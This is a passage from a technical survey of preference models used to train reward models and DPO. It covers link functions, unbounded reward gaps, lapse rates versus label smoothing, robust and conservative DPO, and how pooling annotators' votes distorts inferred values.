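*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses gradient descent in this case for a model that takes a weighted sum of fixed features, which would correspond to training only the last layer of a reward model. The loss falls towards zero roughly as 1/t after t steps, while the weights grow without limit in proportion to ln t. Their direction slowly approaches the one that maximises the margin, which is the smallest gap in the training set for weights of a given size.

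In the long run, the gap on the hardest pairs is therefore close to ln t. A pair that the features separate three times as widely gets a gap of about 3 ln t. After 1,000 steps those gaps would be roughly 7 and 21, and after a million steps 14 and 41. The calculation doesn't include how many people would agree with each label or how strong their preference is. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, which is often used to train networks, lead to a different direction.

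The speed of growth depends on the link. For a single pair with one label, starting at a gap of zero and taking steps of size 1, the pull of an agreeing label gives these approximate gaps:

| Link | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Logistic | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Cauchy | 10.7 | 107 |

The Cauchy link's heavy tail weakens the gradient from contradicting labels but preserves more of the gradient from agreeing labels when the reward gap is large. Rewards that no label contradicts therefore grow fastest under this link.

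A penalty on large rewards gives every pair a finite gap. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared rewards, guarantees a unique solution whatever the outcomes. A Bayesian prior on the rewards has much the same effect. If the penalty on a single pair with gap d is λd²/2, the logistic gap after one vote is 1.6 with λ = 0.1, 3.4 with λ = 0.01 and 5.2 with λ = 0.001. For the same vote at λ = 0.001, the normal link gives 4.5 and the Cauchy link 7.5. More votes still widen the gap. With λ = 0.1, 20 unanimous votes give a logistic gap of 3.9 instead of 1.6. In a neural network the penalty usually falls on the weights, so it limits the gaps only indirectly.

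Early stopping has a similar effect, because reward gaps on unanimous pairs take time to grow. In a single pass through the data, the model trains on each pair only once, and any further change in that pair's gap comes from training on pairs with similar features. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) allows several passes but moves the labels towards the model's predicted probabilities after each one. A label of 1 might become 0.9, and the logistic gradient would then vanish at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Rewards for answers that resemble little else in the data move only slightly before their labels soften.

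In DPO, the same pull acts directly on the policy. A unanimous pair pushes ρ upwards without limit, and the policy can move towards never giving the rejected answer. Some other losses, such as the squared error in IPO, avoid this by setting a finite target for the gap.

### Predicting a comparison that nobody made

Errors in large gaps also affect other pairs, because gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose that a share p of people prefer A to C, and a share q prefer C to B. If F⁻¹ converts a probability back into a gap, the predicted share that prefers A to B is

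F(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q))

With the logistic link, the odds of A over B equal the odds of A over C times the odds of C over B.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, ask how much the prediction moves when p changes slightly. The rate of change is

f(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q)) / f(F⁻¹(p))

If p is close to 1, the gap between A and C is large and the density in the denominator is tiny. If q is close to 0, the two gaps nearly cancel and the numerator is close to its maximum. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily large for every smooth, strictly increasing link that reaches certainty only in the limit.

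In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, 99% of people prefer A to C and 98% prefer B to C. One trained model predicts a 0.9999 probability that A is preferred to C, and another predicts 0.9801, each about 1% away from the data. The second model predicts an even split between A and B. Xu and Kankanhalli report that the first model predicts a 0.96 probability that A is preferred to B, but their formula gives 0.995, so the gap between the two models' predictions is larger than they report.

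The same example works out differently under other links:

| Link | Prediction for A over B if p = 0.9801 | If p = 0.99 | If p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Logistic | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| Laplace | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| Cauchy | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |

Switching to the normal link barely helps. The uniform-noise link avoids the problem because it has a constant slope and falls outside the theorem, but it does so by treating 98% and 99.99% agreement as nearly the same. Xu and Kankanhalli describe this as a trade-off in which a developer can represent very strong preferences or keep predictions stable, but not both.

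Whether the change from 0.9801 to 0.9999 is small depends on the scale. The dissenting share falls from about one person in 50 to one in 10,000, and the logistic gap rises from 3.9 to 9.2. A model that distinguishes those cases should make different predictions about A and B, but there is rarely enough training data to tell them apart. If 10 of 1,000 people prefer C to A, the true share of dissenters could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. With q fixed at 2%, the logistic prediction for A over B then ranges from about 53% to 80%.

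If the known probabilities p and q were spread evenly over all possible combinations, such cases would be fairly rare. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, the logistic prediction would move more than twice as fast as p in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. They find smaller sensitive regions when people rank three or more answers at once, and suggest collecting longer rankings. But that result is about the probability of a complete ranking. The standard model for rankings implies the same Bradley-Terry probability for any two answers, so longer rankings leave a prediction about A and B just as sensitive.

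### Evidence from trained models

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in language models. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons. The share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. They then asked each trained model 200 times which of those two it preferred, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

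The models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. A second model, Zephyr-7B, behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the preference between the first and third changed gradually.

This supports the general idea better than the formula. For these datasets, the logistic rule predicts that most of the swing should happen in the first step. As the share preferring the second animal to the third rises from 0 to 5%, the predicted preference for the first over the third jumps from 0 to 84%. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some large changes fell outside the regions their theory predicts, and suggest that existing biases in the models or optimisation difficulties may be responsible. DPO can also produce sharp swings by itself. With the β of 0.1 they used and an evenly split reference policy, the optimal policy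 gives an answer about 98% of the time when the preference for it is only 60%. The gradual change in the 50% condition, with the same β, is the best evidence that near-unanimity contributed.

Large reward gaps are common in some real reward models. Xu and Kankanhalli scored 8,552 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences with two models and converted the reward gaps to probabilities with the logistic link. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model gave the human-preferred answer a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of pairs, against 2% for a smaller model from OpenAssistant. Both models scored the same pairs, so the difference can't come from the labellers. Nemotron also gave the human-preferred answer a probability below 0.05 in 14% of pairs. If it were trained further on those pairs with the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to each reward gap would start at more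 than 95% of its maximum size.

They also built an example in which these large gaps caused trouble. The prompt was a request for a poison that would make someone ill without killing them. Nemotron gave the reply "Why do you want to know this?" a 0.9993 probability of being preferred to a long, harmful answer. When the researchers added a sentence to the reply in which the assistant said it wasn't sure it wanted to tell the user, the probability fell only to 0.982. Against a shorter and vaguer harmful answer, the same addition cut the probability from 0.95 to 0.44, so the harmful answer now scored higher. The extra sentence lowered the reply's reward by about 3.3 in both comparisons.

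## Allowing for answers given by mistake

Under the logistic link, the probability of choosing the lower-reward response approaches zero as the reward gap grows. But people also make mistakes unrelated to the gap, such as clicking the wrong button, and these don't become rarer as it grows. When nearly everyone agrees on a comparison, such mistakes may account for most of the dissenting answers, so a preference model needs some way to allow for them.

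### Lapses in perception experiments

Psychologists who study perception met this problem first. In a typical experiment, an observer picks which of two displays contains a pattern, and repeats the task at several levels of contrast. The psychometric function is a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer at each contrast level. It starts at 50%, where the observer is guessing, and rises towards 100%. Even when the pattern is obvious, observers sometimes blink or lose concentration and answer wrongly. Psychologists call these errors lapses.

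A single lapse can badly distort the fitted curve. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) gives the example of an observer who has nearly finished six blocks of 50 trials, with a perfect score so far in the easiest block. On the last trial the observer blinks, has to guess, and guesses wrong. The score for that block falls from 100% to 98%, and the slope of the fitted curve falls from 1.045 to 0.560. The original curve gave an error at that level almost no probability, and the fit can only raise that probability by flattening the whole curve. If the curve is allowed to level off below 100%, it does so at 98.6% and the slope barely changes (1.062).

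Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 experiments in which up to 5% of answers to easy stimuli were wrong. Fits that ignored these lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%, and the bias was worst when the experiment included stimuli that observers should get right more than 90% of the time. Collecting more data narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value without reducing the bias. Fits that estimated the lapse rate, capped at 6%, were essentially unbiased from 480 trials upwards. Assuming a fixed non-zero rate worked only if it was within about one percentage point of the true rate, and estimates for a single real observer ranged from 0 to 5%.

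Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, also estimate the lapse rate together with the threshold and slope. Wichmann and Hill report that both they and Treutwein and Strasburger found the estimated lapse rate unreliable, because lapses are rare and most are hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. This is acceptable to psychologists, who only want the threshold and slope, but it matters more in preference modelling, where the inferred size of a large gap depends directly on the assumed lapse rate.

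### A link with a lapse rate

Suppose that a person answers at random with probability ε, the lapse rate, and otherwise follows the link F. The chance of picking A is then

p = ε/2 + (1 − ε)F(d)

Half of the random answers are right, so the share of wrong answers at very large gaps is ε/2. p stays between ε/2 and 1 − ε/2, however large the gap.

Christiano and colleagues used this formula with ε = 0.1 when they fitted rewards to comparisons of video clips. Like the psychologists, they reasoned that human raters have a constant chance of error, which doesn't fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. They list this change among those that helped in early experiments, but their ablation study doesn't test removing it. The study also used synthetic labels that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, so it couldn't have measured any benefit from allowing for human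 mistakes.

Solving the formula for the gap under the logistic link gives

d = ln[(p − ε/2) / (1 − ε/2 − p)]

If 90% of people prefer A and ε = 0.1, this is ln(0.85/0.05) = ln 17, or 2.83, whereas the plain logistic link gives 2.20. The estimated preference is stronger because the lapse model treats half of the choices of B as mistakes. At a share of 95%, mistakes account for all the choices of B, and no finite gap fits. This is the share in the earlier example, where 19 of 20 people prefer A, so its gap rises from 2.94 to infinity.

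Whether this correction is an improvement depends on how people really behave. If they do lapse on 10% of judgements, the plain logistic link compresses the scale, much as lapses flatten a psychometric function. With plentiful data, it would estimate a true gap of 10 as 2.94. But the corrected estimate is sensitive to the assumed lapse rate ε when the observed share is near the maximum the model allows. If 94% of judgements favour one option, the estimated gap is 4.49 with ε = 0.1 and 3.81 with ε = 0.08, and no finite gap fits with ε = 0.12.

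### How the gradient changes

The lapse term multiplies each label's pull under the plain logistic link by the probability that the label is a genuine judgement, given the current gap between the two scores. Suppose the model scores A above B by 5, the lapse rate ε is 0.1, and a label favours B. The probability of getting this label through a lapse is 5%, and the probability of getting it through a genuine preference for B is 0.6%. The label therefore has an 89% chance of being a mistake, and its pull drops from 0.99 to 0.11.

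With the lapse term, the gradient from a contradicting label peaks in size at 0.63, at a reward gap of about 1.5, and then falls off exponentially. At a gap of 10 it is 0.0008, compared with 0.10 under the Cauchy link. The loss on a single label also stays below ln 20, or about 3.0, whereas the Cauchy loss has no upper limit. The lapse term barely changes the gradient from agreeing labels, which at a gap of 5 is 0.0063 instead of 0.0067, so the reward gap on a unanimous pair grows about as fast as it does without the term.

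Like the Cauchy loss, the loss with a lapse term isn't convex, and it can make an early error hard to correct. If the model wrongly scores B above A by 10, each correct label is treated as a probable lapse. Closing that gap takes about 11 gradient steps of size 1 under the plain logistic link and more than 1,200 with the lapse term.

### Label smoothing works in the other direction

Label smoothing is another common response to unreliable labels. The developer keeps the plain logistic link but trains it towards softened labels, for example 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. If a share p of the original labels favours A, the average softened label is

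ε/2 + (1 − ε)p

This looks like the lapse formula, but with p on the other side of the equation. The lapse model assumes that the labels contain random answers and subtracts their effect, whereas smoothing changes the average label as adding random answers would. If the annotators have already lapsed on some judgements, smoothing dilutes their preferences a second time.

The two methods therefore move the gap in opposite directions, as this table shows for ε = 0.1:

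| Share preferring A | Plain logistic gap | With lapse rate | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 | 1.82 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 | 2.15 |
| 99% | 4.60 | Infinite | 2.77 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 2.94 |

Smoothing caps the reward gap on a unanimous pair at ln 19, or 2.94. This is useful to a developer who worries about extreme rewards, but it works as regularisation and isn't a better account of how people err. With β = 1, the 90% preference multiplies the policy's odds by 9 under the plain link, by 17 with the lapse rate and by 6.1 with smoothing.

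### Conservative and robust DPO

Both ideas have versions for direct preference optimisation. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from labels that are flipped at random with a known probability. A person who answers at random is wrong half the time, so a lapse rate of ε is the same as a flip rate of ε/2. (Their paper uses ε for the flip rate.)

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing applied to the DPO loss:

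(1 − ε/2) × [−ln F(βρ)] + (ε/2) × [−ln F(−βρ)]

Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

{(1 − ε/2) × [−ln F(βρ)] − (ε/2) × [−ln F(−βρ)]} / (1 − ε)

Averaged over random flips, the robust DPO loss equals the loss on the clean labels. For a given share of noisy labels favouring A, its minimum is at the same gap as the lapse model's, so a 90% share again gives 2.83. Chowdhury and colleagues set aside the exact lapse likelihood because its average differs from the clean loss, but with enough data and the right ε, the lapse model's loss also has its minimum at the true gap.

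The two losses treat individual labels very differently, however. Chowdhury and colleagues show that conservative DPO subtracts a constant from every label's pull and robust DPO adds one. With ε = 0.1, the pulls are:

| Loss | Contradicting label, gap 0 | Gap 5 | Gap 10 | Agreeing label, gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| Lapse rate in the link | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
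| Conservative DPO | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.95 | −0.043 |
| Robust DPO | 0.56 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.062 |

The negative entry means that, past a gap of 2.94, conservative DPO narrows the gap even when the label matches the model's preference. Robust DPO gives every label, including suspicious ones, slightly more weight than standard DPO does, and relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones.

On a unanimous pair, the constant in robust DPO keeps widening the gap. After 1,000 steps of size 1, the gap is about 58, compared with 6.9 for the plain logistic loss, and the loss falls without limit. The paper's guarantees exclude this unlimited growth by assuming bounded scores. In practice, a developer has to rely on early stopping or some other limit. The correction also needs 1/(1 − ε)² times as much data, according to Chowdhury and colleagues' bound. This factor is 1.23 for a lapse rate of 10% and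 25 for 80%.

The second figure is relevant because their main experiment flipped 40% of the labels, which corresponds to a lapse rate of 80%. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. On clean labels, DPO reached an average reward of 0.99. After 1,000 steps on the noisy labels, robust DPO also reached 0.99, while plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The fitted gaps suggest why conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, did worst. Clean labels always favour the review with the higher classifier score, and flipping 40% of them lowers that rate from 100% to 60%. Plain DPO fits the 60% rate with a gap of 0.41. Smoothing at the true flip rate shrinks the gap to 0.08, while robust DPO keeps widening it.

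The order changed with a separate reward model. A policy trained on the noisy labels reached 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51%, plain DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%. The dialogue result is better evidence for ordinary use than the film-review results, because in the film-review test the experimenters had added exactly the kind of noise that the robust loss corrects.

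*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also finds that DPO is vulnerable to flipped labels, but addresses this by changing how much weight each pair gets in training. This method doesn't require specifying a flip rate, but it adds another parameter that may need tuning for each dataset.

### Testing the lapse term on real choices

A constant error rate can hurt a method that ignores it. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers for robot-control tasks. One of these teachers compares true rewards but flips 10% of its answers, however large the difference in reward. Two leading algorithms, both using the plain logistic link, did fairly well with error-free teachers but often poorly with this one. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether a lapse term would have helped.

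In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested whether including a random-answer rate, estimated from the data, improved predictions of 1,812 human preferences. Fifty people compared short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid, after learning what each move earned or cost. The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could check how well different formulas predicted the choices. They tried three formulas for scoring a clip, each with and without the random-answer rate. For each formula, the average loss on held-out choices was the same to three decimal places either way (0.620, 0.573 and 0.548). Knox and colleagues called this surprising and dropped the term.

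Their screening of participants probably explains part of the result. They collected data from 143 people and removed 58 who did badly on a comprehension test. They then removed another 35 who had, at least once, preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. Hitting a sheep ended the journey and cost $50, so these comparisons were easy and mistakes on them were the most visible. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one such mistake in ten comparisons.

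The remaining comparisons also left little for a lapse term to explain. A perfect model would have a loss of 0.573 if every pair split 74 to 26 (answers of "same" also raise the loss). Near that split, a lapse rate and a slightly smaller reward scale have nearly the same effect, and Knox and colleagues fitted the scale too. So we can infer little from their result about near-unanimous comparisons by unscreened annotators.

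In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted the same formula to choices made by seven open-weight language models, which repeatedly compared pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and radioactive half-lives, with 50 items in each task. The researchers added the random-choice term because the language models sometimes write that they are picking at random when a dilemma is hard. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and compared three statistical models: plain Bradley-Terry, Bradley-Terry with random choices, and a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own rate of random choice. The mixture matched or beat both single-ranking models in most cases. Chawla and colleagues plot the improvement but don't state its size or the estimated rate of random choice.

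Their case for the mixture rests on cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A more often than sampling error would allow. A constant lapse rate can't produce these cycles, because it moves every probability towards one half without changing which answer is more likely to be chosen. Their measure of fit, squared error on probabilities, is also fairly insensitive at the far end of the curve, where predicting 99% instead of 95% changes it very little. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that the random-choice term improves predictions by itself, and it conflicts less with Knox and colleagues' result than it might seem to.

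Chains of comparisons could provide a sharper test. In the earlier example, where 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, a 10% lapse rate lowers the logistic prediction for A over C from 98.8% to 94.7%. That difference is easy to detect, but the Cauchy link predicts 94.9%, and distinguishing it from the lapse model would take more than 100,000 judgements. If 90% also prefer C to a fourth answer, D, the Cauchy link predicts that 96.6% prefer A to D, while the lapse model's prediction stays just below its limit of 95%. About 1,350 judgements of A against D would then be enough to distinguish the two models, if the other shares were known exactly.

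### When mistakes depend on the question

A constant lapse rate suits mistakes like a blink or a slip of the finger, but many labelling mistakes happen because the comparison is hard. If two programs differ only by a hidden bug, nearly everyone who spots it will prefer the correct program, but plenty of annotators won't spot it. Christiano and colleagues' method never learned to beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert from human feedback, and they suspected this was because short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate.

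The language models' factual errors weren't uniform either. In Chawla and colleagues' data, one version of DeepSeek-R1 had particular trouble with Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of its fitted rankings placed Denver third among the 50 cities, and its dominant ranking placed Denver 41st. 13.8% of the triples of cities that included Denver were inconsistent with any single ranking, compared with an average of 5.7%.

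If the chance of a mistake depends only on the reward gap, the lapse model needs no separate repair, because the whole formula is still a function of d and amounts to a link with a different shape. If it depends on the question, no single link is right for every pair. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer one of two poems, and 90% prefer one of two programs. If nobody makes mistakes about the poems, the gap between them is 2.20. If 18% of the answers about the programs are effectively random, the gap there is 4.39, although the votes look the same. (Lasting differences in taste between annotators can also produce a 90% share, with no mistakes at all.)

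Developers can measure carelessness by including some pairs with an obvious answer, like the clips with the sheep, and using the errors to estimate ε rather than to exclude people. But these pairs only measure how often people fail on easy questions. To find out how often annotators miss a hidden bug, a developer needs pairs of programs where someone has already established which one is correct.

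## Agreement among people versus strength of preference

The share of votes an answer wins directly measures only how reliably people tell it apart from the other answer. Reading that share as a measure of how much better the answer is requires a further assumption, which Thurstone's model inherited from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. When people compare lifted weights, the difference they need for a given share of correct answers grows roughly in proportion to the weights, so 200 and 204 grams are about as hard to tell apart as 100 and 102. A scale built from such shares measures how noticeable a difference is, so the same step can represent 2 grams near 100 grams and 4 grams near 200.

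Reward models use the same kind of scale to measure value. The assumption that agreement reflects strength of preference is still current. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on signals of preference strength, describes agreement among annotators as a "particularly clean and informative" signal.

### Two pairs at 99.9%

Suppose 99.9% of people prefer an answer with one spelling mistake corrected to the uncorrected version, and 99.9% also prefer safe medical advice to advice that could kill someone. Any given link function assigns both pairs the same reward gap (6.91 under the logistic link), because the gap depends only on the share of people who prefer the better answer. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer by the same factor in both cases.

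*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar pair of cases to argue against the Bradley-Terry model. A spelling correction is worth little, but people's judgments of it also vary little. Votes depend only on the gap in value relative to this variation, or noise, so a correction worth 0.1 with a noise scale of 0.0145 produces the same votes as a medical difference worth 100 with a noise scale of 14.5.

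The distinction matters when training has to trade one prompt against another. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and another makes small improvements on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. Such trades happen in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the loss on 27% of them was higher at the end than at the start.

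They also prove that no algorithm that sees only which answer is preferred can always find the model the developer would like best. The theorem assumes choices without noise, so it excludes the choice frequencies from which a Bradley-Terry model infers strength of preference. The spelling example is the better argument against Bradley-Terry, because there the frequencies are known and still don't help.

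### Pooling people with different gaps

The shares become harder to interpret when people differ. Suppose that half of the annotators have a gap of 6 in favour of A, and the other half are indifferent. Under the logistic link, 99.75% of the first group and 50% of the second pick A, so the pooled share is 74.9%. The fitted gap is 1.09, although the mean gap is 3. If the first group cared infinitely more, the fitted gap would rise only to 1.10. (The indifferent half has the same effect on the votes as a lapse rate of 50%. Correcting for that rate would give 6, which is the gap of those who care and not the average.)

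Pooling also breaks the rule that gaps add up. Suppose a third answer, B, is halfway between A and a worst answer, C. Half of the annotators have gaps of 3 from A to B and 3 from B to C, and the rest are again indifferent. Pooled, 72.6% prefer A to B, and the same share prefer B to C. From those two shares, the logistic link predicts that 87.6% prefer A to C, but only 74.9% do, even though every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

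This happens because the link is curved. If people chose according to the uniform-noise link, which is a straight line over this range, a population in which half the people had a gap of 1.5 and half had a gap of 0 would produce a share of 68.75%. That converts back to a gap of exactly 0.75, the mean. A developer can't recover the mean by fitting a straight line to people who choose logistically.

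Pooling can even reverse the sign of the gap. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70% mildly prefer one answer and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the majority's gap is 1 and the minority's is 10, the average gap favours the minority's answer by 2.3. The majority's answer still gets 51.2% of the votes, so the logistic fit favours it by about 0.05. Raising the minority's gap to 100 changes almost nothing. (This is an error only if the goal is the highest average value. Someone who thinks that majorities should decide would accept the result.)

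Aouad and colleagues also prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of normally distributed features, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's individual weights in which each person counts according to the variance of their choices. People who are nearly certain on most pairs therefore have little influence.

Their alternative, the sign estimator, replaces the logistic loss with one that counts only whether the model ranks each pair as the annotator did. If individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, it recovers the average order of the answers but not the size of the gaps between them. The half-and-half population meets this condition, but the 70/30 population doesn't. In simulations that didn't assume symmetry, using artificial personas based on real users, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from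 12% to 8%.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

Training will produce rewards whether or not any rewards could match the votes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that true rewards exist. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred answers come from one distribution and the rejected answers come independently from another. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, and that the reward of an answer is

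ln(probability among preferred answers / probability among rejected answers)

Conversely, any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from data of this kind. The formula has no term for how much an answer matters. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit when someone creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, for example by correcting its spelling.

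When no rewards match the votes, the fit minimises the average KL divergence between the true shares and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted rewards therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collected. In the earlier population with answers A, B and C, the mean gap between A and C is 3, but the fitted gap is 1.09 if nearly all comparisons are between those two, 1.42 if all three pairs are equally common, and 1.95 if A and C are almost never compared.

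More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues built two synthetic datasets with the same best-fitting rewards, but a Bradley-Terry model could match only one of them. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards came close to the target in both. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the dataset the model could match and 6.6 in the other.

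Pooled votes can also form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, and everyone always votes according to their ranking, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The log-odds around the loop add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, while reward gaps around any loop must add up to zero.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* asks how a network's internal representation of answers affects this problem. If the network represents A and C identically, it can't tell them apart, but it also no longer sees the cycle. The paper splits the loss in excess of the best possible into two parts, the embedding loss, which comes from merging answers that people distinguish, and the agreement cost, which comes from forcing the remaining shares onto one scale. Its main theorem puts a floor under the total. The floor is twice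 the mean squared error that merging introduces into the shares, plus a term that grows with the frequency and strength of cycles. (The theorem covers rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the shares themselves.)

In experiments with synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, richer representations lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. That minimum probably reflects how the experiments built the representations or fitted the rewards. If a richer representation keeps all the distinctions of a simpler one, any reward defined on the simpler one can also be defined on the richer one, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise.

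### Differences that are hard to see

An even split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first kind of comparison close and the second hidden. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

default + attention × difference in value

where the value is what a person would assign after full consideration, and the default covers influences such as the order of the answers or their format. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the only effect is to rescale the rewards. If attention varies, a subtle danger may get a 55% share while an obvious spelling mistake gets 99.9%.

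Varying attention can also produce the wrong ranking even when most people prefer the better answer in every pair. For example, suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. About 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. If the three pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit orders the answers by their average share of wins (called the Borda count in voting theory). This puts B first, with 64% to A's 60%.

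Xing proves that votes alone can't identify the true values without further assumptions. For any rewards, some set of defaults makes the model reproduce the observed shares exactly, so adding votes or using a larger reward model doesn't solve this.

Xing also tested for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Patterns that no single set of scores could produce accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where such a set existed (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, as the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could have produced this misfit without differences in attention. When ties counted as half a win, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06).

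Response times could add information that votes lack. In 31,854 judgements of which of two bars was closer to a target angle, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried some. But a quick response shows that a difference is easy to see. People would presumably spot the spelling mistake quickly too, so response times would help more with hidden dangers than with trivial corrections.

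### How much average value pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the damage. Every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses by the logistic link, with

reward gap = s × difference in utility

The constant s, which Gölz and colleagues call β, is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose. It is unrelated to the KL penalty. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons.

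If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

D is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and s, the reward gap between the best and worst possible answers. It measures how far the curve bends, and would be 1 for a straight line. If people pick the best answer over the worst 99.9% of the time, s is 6.91 and D is 3.46.

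The proof uses a population whose votes split evenly on every pair of answers. For s = 6.91, suppose that 3.3% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest, while the other 96.7% get 0.01 from every answer except the special one, which gives them 0. The many weak preferences against the special answer exactly balance the few strong ones in its favour. The special answer has an average utility of 0.033 and the others have 0.0097, but the votes don't show which one is special. If users provide several comparisons each, a method could in principle look for patterns within one person's choices. The bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote.

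The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably. As s grows, each person's choices depend less on how strongly they prefer one option to the other, and in the limit they depend only on which option they prefer.

RLHF can do worse than this bound. Without a KL limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, its distortion is at most D², or 12 in the example, and at least about s for large s. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. The construction that shows this has two answers that people mostly compare with a third, very popular one. Fitting those common comparisons well makes the reward less accurate on the rare comparison between the two, and the KL limit then forces the policy to choose between them. Gölz and colleagues do not settle whether this can happen when the compared answers come from the reference policy.

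Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no rewards and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, achieves D in every setting of the model. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend this guarantee to every group in a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method gives different users different mixtures of answers. They also prove that the loss nearly vanishes for a group whose members share a favourite answer, if the KL limit allows the policy to give that answer.

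These are worst cases, and distortion may be much smaller on ordinary data. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one choice per person, and measured the results on held-out ratings. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with their method.

### Asking how much better

The obvious remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer an answer. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, give a family of models for such answers. Let g be the grade on a comparison, for example from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). The developer chooses a root law q(g), the distribution of grades when the two answers are equally good. For a reward gap d, the probability of a grade is proportional to

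q(g) × exp(g d)

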